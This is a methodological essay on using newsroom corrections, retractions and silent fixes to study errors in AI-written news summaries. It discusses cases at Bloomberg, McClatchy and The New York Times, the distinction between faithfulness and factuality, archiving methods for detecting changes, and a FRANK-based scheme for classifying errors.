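# Newsroom corrections as evidence of errors in AI news summaries

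## Corrections, AI news summaries and the meaning of faithfulness

News organisations now publish short AI-written summaries of human journalists' work. The AI systems are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and they sometimes make mistakes. A publisher that learns of a mistake may issue a correction, a public notice that it published something wrong and has changed it. Bloomberg had to correct at least three dozen AI-written summaries in early 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*.

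There is a decent case for using public corrections to study how AI summaries fail in use. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of summaries with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of texts and a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Nobody relies on the summaries in a benchmark, and some of the texts are deliberately difficult. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) drew on a collection in which some passages combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, to trick a model into mixing them up. A correction, by contrast, concerns a summary that a newsroom gave its own readers. At least one editor has reviewed the mistake and agreed that it was wrong, and the notice often gives the wrong version next to the right one.

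Editors check whether the statements in a summary are true, while benchmark designers check whether the source text supports them. Anyone who treats these two checks as the same will blame AI models for some reporters' mistakes and overlook a class of mistakes that the models do make.

### How AI summaries enter news work

The most visible AI summaries are bullet points above an article. The Wall Street Journal runs three under the heading "Key Points", with a "What's this?" button that explains where they came from (Roush, 2025, *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*). The BBC began a public trial of similar "at a glance" summaries in June 2025. Its journalists use a single approved prompt and review and edit every output before publication, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). Such bullet points are the easiest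 AI summaries to check because the source text is directly below them.

In 2026 The New York Times went further and tested AI summaries that no Times journalist reads before they reach the public. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, reported in August that the paper had quietly given a small subset of visitors a new AI-powered search page. It answers a query with links, excerpts and a summary of several sentences generated from Times journalism. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*, points out that Tani does not say what happens when one of these summaries contains an error.

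Google has also been pitching summaries to publishers. In February 2026 it showed a tool called Summarizer API to the Washington Post, NPR, People Inc. and other outlets at a meeting in New York, according to Bloomberg's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026). Google asked its guests to put away their phones and not record anything. A product manager who works on applications for the Chrome browser gave the demonstration, and the guests were unenthusiastic.

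Chrome already had a feature of the same name, probably the same product or a close relative. Viana (2025), in *The Summarizer API helps Bright Sites and Terra create engaging article summaries*, which Google published, describes two uses. At Terra, a Brazilian portal, the feature drafts a summary, which journalists edit and publish as one version for everybody. At The Standard in London, a small model inside the browser writes the summary on the reader's own computer, in whatever style that reader prefers. According to MDN's *Summarizer API*, a reference page for web developers, the model may also differ from one browser to another. Two readers of the same article in The Standard may therefore see different summaries, and the publisher may have a copy of neither, so it is hard to see what text a correction would apply to.

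AI tools also produce shorter versions of stories that a newsroom has already published. McClatchy, a US newspaper chain that owns the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, has a "content scaling agent" that does this using Anthropic's model Claude. An editor or reporter gives it the web address of one or more McClatchy stories and picks up to five target audiences, and it returns a draft of 200 to 1,500 words. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes one example. On April 9, 2026, the Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about the supermarket chain Publix and the scales its customers have used to weigh themselves for decades. Eight days later it ran a bulleted "What to Know" version of 212 words, including the AI disclaimer, with a link to the original.

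McClatchy states in its AI policy that editors review summaries before publication, but labelling is less consistent. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania marks such stories as "produced with AI assistance", but a McClatchy executive told staff in March that drafts which reporters substantially rework may need no AI label, according to TheWrap. Since an April update, the tool no longer automatically adds a disclaimer to one of its formats, an explainer worded for Google's search engine. A reader who finds a correction under an unlabelled story may be unable to tell that software wrote the first draft.

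In *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, Arana (2026) reports a problem similar to McClatchy's. The Daily Beast tried AI on its "cheats", which are 150-word news summaries, and an error got through despite the guardrails.

Readers don't always know when they are reading an AI summary. A reporter may ask an AI tool to condense speeches or documents, treat the result as notes, and write an article from them. This happened in a 2026 New York Times story about Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, which presented an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the opposition leader, as a direct quotation from him. *Erroneous AI* (2026), an item in the Columbia Journalism Review, reprints part of the newspaper's notice about the error, in which the Times conceded that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. Without that notice, outsiders could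 not have known that the article contained an AI summary. Outsiders also usually can't tell what text the tool was summarizing, which makes it difficult to judge how far the summary strayed from it.

### Corrections, retractions, editor's notes and silent fixes

A correction deals with a particular statement. A retraction is a public notice that withdraws a whole article or summary. Editors use an editor's note more loosely, to explain a problem with a piece, often with how it was reported or written, whether or not any fact in the text has changed. A silent fix is a change or removal that a publisher makes after publication without public notice.

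Journalists do not distinguish sharply between these terms. CJR calls the Times notice about Poilievre both a correction and an editor's note. Both labels have some justification, because the Times used the notice to admit a false statement and to explain how the reporter came to make it. A researcher who searched only for the word "correction" could easily miss such notices.

A retraction also doesn't have to mean that anything in the article was false. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had broken the site's rules by using ChatGPT in the editing process. Tobitt (2026) records this in a running list of such incidents in *AI in journalism*. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. The list also includes a Guardian article that was replaced by a notice saying the paper had taken it down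 "for editorial reasons". Because the notice is public, it counts as a retraction, but it is almost useless as evidence about errors.

The publisher nearly always decides how to handle an error, though in Britain, for example, the press regulator IPSO can require a member publication to print a correction. Readers, sources and reporters can ask for a correction, but an editor has to approve it. At a large paper, that editor often works full-time on standards. Decisions about retractions tend to go to the most senior editors and sometimes the lawyers. One person with access to the publishing system can make a silent fix alone.

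The publisher also decides whether there was an error. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used McClatchy's tool to make a new version of a story about allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence combined the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, and missed the problem. After publication the Bee removed the sentence without printing a correction, which CJR considered an apparent violation of McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, the company's executive vice president of local news, gave a different account, saying that journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement. Whether the change fixed a fairly serious mistake or was ordinary editing for clarity, it left no correction for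 a researcher to find.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if its source text supports every claim in the summary. It is factual if every claim is true, whatever the source contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for machine-written summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A faithful summary can paraphrase the source and include anything a reader could infer from it.

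An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a local paper reports that Eastmere council voted 9 to 4 to close the Mill Lane library, and that the library will shut on June 1. The vote count is right, but the reporter misread the council's papers, and the library will actually shut on July 1. The article does not mention that the library opened in 1962. An AI tool summarizing this article could write any of the following sentences.

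| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the article | "Councillors voted 9 to 4 to close the library." | "The library will shut on June 1." (The article has the same wrong date.) |
| Unfaithful to the article | "The library opened in 1962." (The article does not mention this.) | "Councillors voted 9 to 4 to keep the library open." |

The newspaper's editor has reason to correct the sentences in the right-hand column. A benchmark that scores strictly for faithfulness penalises the sentences in the bottom row. Only the claim that councillors voted to keep the library open is an error by both standards.

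Readers are unlikely to complain about the sentence about 1962, and an editor who looks it up will find that it is true, so the paper has nothing to correct. The benchmark still counts it as an error. The June date was in the article, so the tool was right to include it in the summary. When the council complains, though, the paper will correct the article and, if it is careful, the summary as well. A researcher who collects correction notices on AI summaries without opening the articles will then count the reporter's mistake as an AI error.

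A benchmark cannot catch the wrong date, because its scoring rule involves only the summary and its source text. FactCC, an early detector (a program that automatically judges whether a summary is faithful to its source), is typical. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) explains that FactCC classifies each sentence of the summary by whether the source entails it. This procedure does not include checking the date with the council.

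The tool might even have written that the library will shut on July 1, perhaps because the right date appeared in its training data. That sentence would be true but conflict with the article. In a similar example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is unfaithful even though it is correct.

Quotations are different because a claim about what someone said is itself true or false. If a summary attributes to the council leader a remark that is not in the article, the summary is unfaithful, and it is also false unless the leader made the same remark elsewhere. The leader is likely to notice, too, so corrections should track faithfulness fairly well for quotations and attributed claims, and much less well for background detail such as the age of a building.

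### Contradiction errors and unsupported additions

Unfaithful statements come in two kinds. A contradiction error conflicts with the source text, like the sentence saying that Eastmere's councillors voted to keep the library open. An unsupported addition is a statement that the source text neither supports nor contradicts. If the summary had said that the closure would save the council £200,000 a year, and the article didn't mention savings, that would be an unsupported addition, whether or not the figure was correct.

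Researchers generally call contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and unsupported additions "extrinsic" ones. Some papers define these terms slightly differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source. In one of their examples, a model's summary of a BBC article about the London mayoral race included the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm that he had held the office. Bao and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for statements that the passage contradicts. The article did not strictly rule out that Khan was a former mayor, so by their definition the phrase looks more like an unsupported addition.

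They also disagree about additions that are true. Another model's summary of the same article correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which did not appear in the text. Maynez and colleagues class the year as an extrinsic hallucination, and note that the human journalist's summary also included it. Bao and colleagues would not class it as extrinsic, because they use that term only for additions that are not factual. They call true and welcome additions "benign".

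Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a true addition is a fault. They considered additions acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that additions could improve a summary. A good sports report, after all, draws on knowledge of the game that is not in the match statistics.

This seems a little too lenient for a newsroom. A model that adds the year a library opened without a source is doing the same thing whether the year is right or wrong, because no reporter has checked it. Only a wrong year can lead to a correction, so a collection of corrections will miss every unsourced addition that happened to be true.

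## Finding the corrections and deciding which ones count

No complete list of corrected AI summaries exists, so researchers have to compile their own from notices under articles, newspapers' correction pages, press reports, trackers kept by trade publications, and databases of AI incidents. These sources overlap less than one might expect. The largest known batch of corrections, at Bloomberg, is missing from two well-known lists of AI failures in the media.

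### Notices and press reports

The notice under an article is the best evidence, but to find it a researcher has to know which article to open or guess which words the editor used. Notices can also appear late. Tobitt records that The New York Times added its note about the false Poilievre quotation on May 1, 2026, more than two weeks after publication. A copy of the article saved in its first week would not include the note. CJR credits Michelle Cyca, a journalist at The Narwhal, with pointing out the note on Bluesky.

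Some notices give very little detail about the errors. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-written fact box about an author, with mistakes about his prizes and books. In its correction, which Tobitt quotes, the paper explained at some length that it was testing new tools and that a human check had failed, but it didn't identify any of the wrong prizes or books.

Some newspapers, including The New York Times, also gather their corrections on one page. This saves a lot of searching, but each page covers only one publisher. Editors don't have to mention that software wrote a sentence they correct, so searching the page for "AI" will miss the corrections that leave this out. A newsroom may also not list the removal of a summary box if it considers the box a feature of the website rather than part of the article.

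Press reports can reveal errors that never led to a correction notice. The Sacramento Bee's deleted sentence is known only because CJR wrote about it. The same CJR item mentions that evening roundups made with McClatchy's tool had mixed up the days of the week, a kind of small mistake that rarely gets coverage. According to MediaPost, a tool called LETO at Politico updated its summaries so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and it put factual and spelling errors on the home page. Because a home page changes all day, there may be no lasting page on which to post a notice.

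The drawback is that reporters choose what is interesting. They write about famous newspapers and embarrassing mistakes, and they cover a product mostly when it is new.

### Bloomberg's corrections

Bloomberg switched on its AI summaries at 7:30 am New York time on January 15, 2025, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. Each summary was three bullet points above a new story by a Bloomberg journalist. The company launched them on its terminal, the data and news system it sells to financial firms. It had already introduced AI summaries of companies' earnings calls there, according to The TRADE's *Bloomberg launches gen AI summarisation tool for news*. Roush (2025) reported in *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries* that the company's subject experts evaluated the bullet points to refine the model. Bloomberg's website also showed the summaries, in a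 "takeaways" carousel at the top of most stories.

The figure of at least three dozen corrected summaries comes from a late-March New York Times report by Katie Robertson, which Talking Biz News quotes. Her example was a summary that gave the wrong timing for a tariff, although the article below it gave the correct timing.

The Washington Times (2025) made its own count on March 29, using a Google search, and found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. It described three of them, including one whose summary misreported a trade union's position on the sale of some steel mills.

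Adding these numbers to get 56 errors would be a mistake, because both newspapers were looking at the same product over roughly the same ten weeks, and many of the 20 removals are probably among the 36 corrections. The two counts are still compatible, since both are minimums and the newspapers may have counted different things. Bloomberg can correct a summary by rewriting a bullet point or removing the whole box, and The Washington Times counted only removals. A Google search also doesn't cover the terminal, so it would miss a summary that Bloomberg changed only there.

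Checking either count is difficult. The Times report was only 545 words long (Price, 2025, *NY Times*), too short to list 36 articles. The Washington Times did not print its list of 20. A researcher studying the Bloomberg cases has to find the notices again nearly two years later, and some may have changed or disappeared.

Bloomberg replied that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards" and told the Times that it publishes thousands of articles each day. Siegler reproduces the statement in *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem* and objects that even a 1 percent failure rate is too high for a feature displayed so prominently. A more basic problem is that the statement doesn't explain who judged the summaries, how many they read, or what counted as failing. An accurate summary might fail because it was badly written, and an inaccurate one might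 pass because nobody compared it closely with the article.

The company added that its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. Three days later, Darcy (2025) reported in *Bloomberg and the Bots* that staff disagreed and said they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. If journalists could check every summary before publication, the corrections show the errors they missed. Otherwise, the corrections also include obvious mistakes that any editor would have caught, and so give a better picture of the model's raw output.

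Nobody appears to have repeated either count since March 2025, and Bloomberg doesn't seem to have published the figures behind its 99 percent. The numbers are still useful as a record of a large newsroom's first ten weeks with AI summaries, but they shouldn't be used to describe the models of late 2026.

### Trackers and incident databases

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps what is probably the most useful running list of AI mistakes in journalism. Tobitt compiles it and asks readers to send cases she has missed. The October 13, 2026 version has 33 entries, which fall roughly into the following groups.

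| Main problem | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or impersonated authors | 12 | Science removed an article by someone posing as a real freelance journalist |
| Invented quotations | 4 | The New York Times and Poilievre |
| AI-written text full of errors | 4 | Politiken's fact box |
| Opinion articles written with AI help | 4 | A Harvard professor's column in the Financial Times |
| Leftover chatbot text | 3 | A Bristol Live post on Facebook that ended with an offer to shorten it further |
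| Fake experts | 2 | An art therapist whose details turned out to be false |
| Altered or AI-generated images | 2 | Thai police officers supposedly undercover in drag |
| Plagiarism | 1 | A New York Times book review with material from The Guardian |
| Wrong byline | 1 | Cleveland.com put a reporter's name on a story while she was on her honeymoon |

Over a third of Tobitt's entries are about who wrote an article. No entry covers Bloomberg's or the Sacramento Bee's summaries. Tobitt set out to collect the main scandals, and a wrong bullet point above a correct article seldom causes one. The four entries on invented quotations are closest to the subject, because in each a journalist had asked an AI tool to summarize a text or pull quotations from it.

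The tracker is a poor basis for statistics, even about scandals. It has two entries from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 21 from the first nine and a half months of 2026. The rise from ten to 21 is weak evidence that AI mistakes in journalism doubled, because the page seems to date from 2026. Tobitt would then have recorded that year's events as they happened and looked back for the earlier ones. The entries also vary widely in size. Business Insider's removal of 38 essays is one entry, and so is the Cleveland.com byline.

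Press Gazette also rewrites the page in place. An earlier 2026 version of Tobitt's page opened with what was then the latest case, a column by a fake author in the Mississippi Free Press. By October the introduction led with newer cases. Anyone who cites a total from the tracker should save a copy and give its date.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, compiled a list of notable AI failures in 2025. The list follows an older tradition of collecting newsroom mistakes, which includes Regret the Error, a blog about media errors that Indicator's co-founder Craig Silverman started in 2004. The 2025 list leaves out deliberate misuse, such as scams and disinformation. Its seven "media fails" include a synthetic image that several Italian news outlets ran as real. Bloomberg isn't on the list either.

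The failures on Indicator's list that most resemble a bad news summary are in other groups. Google put AI-written headlines on stories in its Discover feed, and one of them turned a story about exploits in a video game into "BG3 players exploit children". xAI's chatbot Grok garbled a fact check and inverted its findings. In both cases, software misrepresented a text that somebody else had written. Both belong in a study of AI summaries in general, but a newsroom's corrections would never include them because the companies that published the errors were not newsrooms.

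Incident databases have a much wider scope. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers press articles about AI and groups them into events. AI then labels each article as an incident (harm has happened), a hazard (harm could plausibly happen) or complementary information. One event, *Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns*, covers the BBC's February 2025 study of four AI assistants and includes more than 30 articles.

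The labels on those articles are inconsistent. The monitor classifies a BBC article headlined "AI chatbots unable to accurately summarise news, BBC finds" as a hazard, but a Yahoo article with the same headline as an incident. It classifies The Hill's report on the study as an incident and Newsmax's as complementary information. A researcher who filtered the monitor for incidents would keep some reports of this event and lose others for no good reason. Counting articles would be worse, since it would turn one study into dozens of failures. The event was also a test of chatbots by journalists, so no publisher had anything to correct.

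The AI Incident Database, a separate project, also stores press reports. One record holds a story about the AI "rewrite desk" at the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, which turned a reporter's notes on 41 sheriff's cruisers into a 600-word article. Four current and former journalists at the paper complained that reliance on AI had hurt editorial quality. A record like this is a good reason to check the Plain Dealer's corrections, but a general complaint about quality can't go into a dataset of errors.

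### Four conditions for including a case

With sources this mixed, most of the work lies in throwing things out. A case should go into the dataset only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. A source text existed, and it is possible to say which text it was.
2. An AI system condensed that text.
3. A publisher put the result in front of readers.
4. Someone has described the error well enough to identify the statement that was wrong.

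Bloomberg's summaries clearly qualify because the source text is the article under the bullet points, the company says that AI wrote them, readers saw them, and journalists have described several of the errors. Each summary still has to meet the conditions on its own. According to The Washington Times, Bloomberg removed one tariff summary for an unspecified "inaccuracy". That summary belongs in a count of removals, but nobody can classify the error without the original wording. It is better to keep two totals, one for everything the publisher corrected or withdrew and a smaller one for errors with a description.

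The Daily Beast's "cheats" are harder to classify. Arana published his account of the experiment in his own newsletter on October 30, 2026, after a magazine commissioned it but didn't run it. AI condensed news stories into the cheats, so there was a source text, and the error apparently reached readers. To use the case, a researcher needs both the faulty cheat and the story behind it. According to Arana's title, the AI failed to "check facts", which could mean that it changed something in the source story or repeated a mistake already there. The case should stay on the pending list until someone has compared the two texts.

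The Daily Beast's *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* should make that search easier. It lists summarization as the first use of AI and commits the newsroom to disclosing every use to the audience and fact-checking it rigorously before publication. If the newsroom followed the code, its AI-written summaries are labeled. The code includes no commitment on how the newsroom will correct AI errors.

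The summer reading list that ran in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer in May 2025 clearly doesn't count as a summary error. It appears in both Press Gazette's tracker and Indicator's list, and it is probably the best-known AI error in American newspapers. A freelance writer used an AI agent to produce it for King Features, a syndication company, and some of the recommended books don't exist. But the agent wasn't summarizing a source text that the list could misrepresent.

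The Los Angeles Times case is a less clear-cut exclusion. In March 2025 the paper introduced Insights, a tool that added AI-written material to opinion articles, and soon removed the tool's output from a column about the Ku Klux Klan in Anaheim. Siegler refers to the paper's trouble with "AI summaries", so a search for that phrase will find the case. But the passage that caused the outcry was commentary offering different views from the columnist's, and a counterargument is supposed to depart from the article it answers. Insights also restated the columnist's own points in a few bullets, and a mistake in those would count.

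The requirement that AI condensed something also rules out CNET's corrections, although the numbers are unusually good. The technology site corrected 41 of 77 articles written with its AI tool in 2022 and early 2023, after editors had reviewed them all. But the tool expanded outlines by CNET's editors into explainers about personal finance, as Tobitt's entry shows, so this is not an error rate for AI summaries. Expanding an outline gives a model much more room to make things up than shortening a finished article does.

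A more surprising exclusion is an article in the Danish newspaper Berlingske. A journalist meant to have an AI tool summarize experts' quotations from one of the paper's earlier articles, but the article never reached the tool, which made up the results. The output presumably looked like a summary, but because the tool had no source text, the error is not evidence of how well it would have summarized the article. Such cases might be worth keeping in a separate file, because a newsroom that automates its summaries will eventually run the software without any source text.

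An AI summary can also be controversial without containing a known error. The Financial Times put a notice on the Harvard professor's column in August 2026 because he had broken its rules by using AI to condense a longer draft. Nothing in the notice indicates that the shorter version misstated anything.

"Published" should cover anything that a publisher delivered to readers, whichever department was responsible. Politico's Report Builder, which generates reports for subscribers, produced false statements. A senior editor argued that the newsroom's usual standards couldn't apply because the tool sits "outside the newsroom", according to MediaPost. The false statements could still mislead subscribers, so they count. The record should note the editor's position because it makes a public correction less likely. Drafts that editors caught before publication don't count. For example, the Toronto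 magazine The Grind delayed an issue in 2025 after its editors began to suspect that several articles they had commissioned were AI-written.

### Finding changes that nobody announced

Archived copies of web pages can reveal errors that a newsroom fixed without posting a notice. If a summary gives one date on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, a researcher with both copies can see the change.

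*NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) is the largest public collection of this kind for news. It holds 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 news outlets, dating from 2006 to 2021. Each web address counts as one article, and each publication to that address counts as a version. The versions came from NewsSniffer, a website that monitors changes to news articles, and from Twitter accounts that did the same using a program called DiffEngine. The collection ends before newsrooms adopted the current kind of AI summary, so it is useful here for its method.

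The method works by matching sentences between an older and a newer version. A sentence with no match in the newer version is a deletion, and one with no match in the older version is an addition. A matched sentence whose wording has changed is an edit. To decide whether sentence $p$ matches sentence $q$, Spangher and colleagues take each word of $p$, find the most similar word in $q$, and average the results:

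$$\mathrm{Sim}(p,q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u\in p}\max_{v\in q} s(u,v)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in $p$, and $s(u,v)$ measures how similar the words $u$ and $v$ are. In the simplest version, $s$ is 1 if they are forms of the same word and 0 otherwise. The program compares sentences in one direction only, because journalists often merge them. A short sentence merged into a long one still gets a high score when compared with the long one, even though the reverse comparison would give a low score.

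Suppose the Eastmere paper's summary first read "Councillors voted 9 to 4 to keep the library open", and the paper later changed it to "Councillors voted 9 to 4 to close the library". Eight of the ten words in the old sentence also appear in the new one, so the similarity is 0.8. With a threshold below that, the program would correctly pair the sentences and record an edit, but it would not detect that the meaning had reversed. Changing "shut" to "close", which keeps the meaning the same, would also count as an edit, with an even higher score.

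The matching is fairly reliable. Spangher and colleagues had two expert annotators match sentences by hand in 280 documents, then used half the results to set the threshold and half to test the program. The best version, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling, scored 89.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure lowered by both missed and false matches.

Sorting the changes afterwards is much harder, because news articles often change for reasons other than errors. The collection contains 26.6 million edited sentences, 10.2 million additions and 5.4 million deletions. In many of these changes, reporters are adding what they have just learned, such as a rising death toll or the result of an election. Finding the corrections by hand would be impractical without some way to narrow the search.

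A reasonable way to detect silent fixes to AI summaries is to save the summary and the article together at each check. If a fact in the summary changed but the article didn't, the change may well be a silent fix, though the publisher might also have generated a new summary with a newer model. If both changed, the summary was probably updated to match new reporting. If only the article changed, a summary that was faithful to the earlier version can contradict the new one, even though the model made no mistake. A researcher who saved only the final article would wrongly record this as an AI error.

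Copying has to start early and be frequent. Spangher and colleagues found that the median time between updates was under two hours at outlets known for breaking news. A daily copy would miss a summary that was wrong from nine until ten in the morning. Someone should also check that the copies include the summary, since some archiving programs save only the main text of an article and may skip a separate box above it.

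### What to record

The record for each case should let another person repeat the judgement without having to trust the first researcher. These fields are enough for most purposes.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identity | Publisher, headline, web address, and one case number for all reports of the same error |
| Source text | The full text as it stood when the AI tool condensed it |
| Original summary | The exact wording that readers saw, and when it appeared |
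| Outcome | The new wording, or the fact that the publisher removed the summary, with the date |
| Notice | Its exact wording and type (correction, retraction, editor's note), or "none" |
| Error | The wrong statement, and any passage in the source text that bears on it |
| Source also wrong? | Yes, no or unknown |
| Production | The AI tool, any human review, and any AI label |
| Discovery | Who noticed the error, and how the researcher found the case |

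The source text is the field that people are most likely to fill in badly, because the publisher may have corrected the article along with the summary before a researcher sees it. Suppose the Eastmere paper has changed the library's closing date in its article to July 1. The old summary, which gives June 1, now looks like a contradiction error, even though the AI tool copied the reporter's original date correctly. If no copy of the original article survives, "unknown" is the right entry under "Source also wrong?", even when the AI tool seems to be the obvious source of the error.

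"Unknown" will also be a common entry under production, because publishers rarely name the model and a policy requiring human review is only weak evidence that someone reviewed a particular summary carefully.

Knowing how each correction was found makes it possible to estimate how many the search missed. Suppose one person searches for correction notices and another works independently from press reports. If they find nearly the same cases, there may not be many more that such searches could find. If their lists hardly overlap, there are probably a lot more.

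## Classifying the errors in published AI summaries

Once the records are in order, each error needs a category so that researchers can check whether AI summaries get dates wrong more often than names, and whether the errors that newsrooms correct resemble those found in laboratory tests. A new set of categories would rule out the second comparison, so it is better to use an existing one. The obvious candidate is FRANK, a 2021 scheme, with a few changes for news.

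### Six categories

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors mainly by which part of the sentence is wrong. They drew on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes a statement as an action or relation, the people and things that take part in it, and circumstances such as time and place. Their categories include errors in each of these parts, wrong connections between statements, and information that isn't in the article.

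Suppose that in the Eastmere article, councillors voted 9 to 4 to close the Mill Lane library on June 1, after the government cut the council's grant. Martin Dale, the council leader, proposed the closure, and Tom Finch, the librarian, opposed it.

| Category | Name in FRANK | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | Predicate error | "Finch supported the closure." |
| Wrong person or thing | Entity error | "Finch proposed the closure." |
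| Wrong time, place or amount | Circumstance error | "The library will close on June 11." |
| Wrong reference | Coreference error | "Finch opposed the closure. He had proposed it to the council." |
| Wrong link between statements | Discourse link error | "The government cut the grant because the library was closing." |
| Not in the article | Out of article error | "The closure will save £200,000 a year." |

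In the fourth example, the second sentence would be correct if "he" meant Dale.

This table differs from FRANK in two ways. It has no category for sentences too ungrammatical to mean anything, because current models hardly ever write them. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) also dropped that category. The table also groups amounts with times and places. Pagnoni and colleagues don't list amounts among the circumstances, and a wrong number could equally be a wrong attribute of a person or thing. Keeping all figures together means coders don't have to decide whether the "nine" in "nine councillors" describes the councillors or the vote. Marking the amounts lets anyone comparing results with FRANK's recategorize them later.

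Researchers still use these categories. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) describes them in plain words in its instructions for an AI model that judges summaries. *Don't Scroll Back* (August 2026) uses nearly the same list, but counts a statement as outside content only if it is a specific fact that a reader couldn't reasonably infer from the source. This narrower test is better for news because a fair inference is still faithful. *Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts the scheme to summaries for analysts and leaves out the two categories about connections between statements.

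FRANK's own error rates are much too old to use. Three people checked each of 2,250 summaries and 60 percent had at least one error, but the models dated from 2021 or earlier. The effect of length is probably more durable. In summaries of about three sentences, the most common errors were wrong persons or things and wrong references. In single-sentence summaries, the most common were content from outside the article and wrong persons or things, and there were no reference or linking errors. McClatchy's 200-word rewrites therefore have more room for reference errors, such as a wrong "she", than Bloomberg's bullet points do, and a difference between the two publishers in that category might be due only to format.

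It is safer to record both an error's category and whether it is a contradiction or an unsupported addition, because the category doesn't always determine which it is. The first five categories usually contain contradictions and the sixth contains additions, but a "he" with no clear referent, for example, doesn't contradict anything.

### Bloomberg's tariff and fund errors

Press accounts describe four of Bloomberg's errors in enough detail to attempt to classify them. None of the accounts quotes the faulty bullet point, so all four classifications are provisional.

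The tariff summary in the New York Times report dates from March 26, 2025, when Bloomberg broke the news that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day. According to the passage Price reprints, the summary gave the wrong time for a broader tariff action. The action and the person taking it were apparently correct, so the error is coded as "wrong time, place or amount". If the article gave no time for the broader action, then the AI tool added one, and the error would belong under "not in the article" instead.

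The Washington Times reported that Bloomberg took down a tariff summary that same week because it lacked attribution for when the tariffs would begin. This could be the same summary. If so, the two descriptions point to different errors, either a wrong date or a date that the summary stated as fact but the article attributed to someone. Only the text of the bullet point could show which error it was.

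Bloomberg also removed the summary of a March 6 article about tariffs on Canada. According to the Korean blogger 김종찬안보 (2025), in *AI Article Error Bloomberg Summaries Removed, LA Times Tool Removed*, the summary put the tariffs in 2024, the previous year, which is a wrong time. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *Navigating the AI News Frontier*, the summary wrongly claimed that Trump had already imposed the tariffs. That would be a wrong action, because the summary would have turned a plan into an event. Both accounts are secondhand, but the blogger's fits the calendar better, since the tariffs had already taken effect on March 4. The code should be wrong time, with a note about the other version.

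The Canada case also shows why coders should treat an article's publication date as part of the source text. Reporters often write "on Tuesday" and leave out the year. Without the publication date, nothing in such an article would contradict a summary that put the tariffs in 2024.

The fund error comes from the same podcast notes, so the evidence for it is weak. A summary of a story about sustainable fund managers mixed up actively managed funds, whose managers pick the investments, with passively managed ones, which track an index, and this led to incorrect figures. A coder could record this as a wrong thing, a wrong amount, or both. Suppose the article reported that investors took $3 billion out of active funds and put $5 billion into passive ones, and the summary had $5 billion going into active funds. Changing "active" to "passive" would correct both the fund type and the figure, so this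 counts as one error, a wrong thing.

### When one error fits two categories

Bloomberg's steel summary is harder to classify. The Washington Times reported that Bloomberg removed it for incorrectly stating that the United Steelworkers union opposed "the mill owner's plans". The summarized article was probably a Bloomberg story from that week that other sites republished, one of them under the title *USW says Ancora aims to sell mills to fund US Steel revival*. Only the date and subject connect the summary to that story.

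That story describes two plans for US Steel. Ancora, an investor with 1 percent of the company, wanted to replace the board, sell the newer mills in Arkansas, and invest the money in older mills where the union's members work. The union was "scrutinizing" this plan. It also repeated its opposition to the other plan, a merger with Nippon Steel.

If the summary said the union opposed Ancora's plan, the AI tool might have used the wrong verb, "opposes" where the article had "is scrutinizing", which would be coded as wrong action. Or it might have attached the right verb to the wrong plan, which would be coded as wrong thing. The phrase "mill owner" makes the error harder to classify, because US Steel owned the mills and the union did oppose US Steel's merger. Either the newspaper used the phrase loosely or this isn't the right article.

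A workable rule is to pick the category whose repair changes the fewest words and, in a tie, to keep what the sentence is about and correct what it asserts. Here the repairs tie because each replaces one phrase. The reported error concerns the union's attitude to certain plans, so the coder keeps the plans and corrects the attitude. The coder therefore classifies the error as a wrong action or relation and records "wrong person or thing" as a second choice. Anyone who disagrees with the rule can then recalculate the totals with the second choices and see whether the conclusions change.

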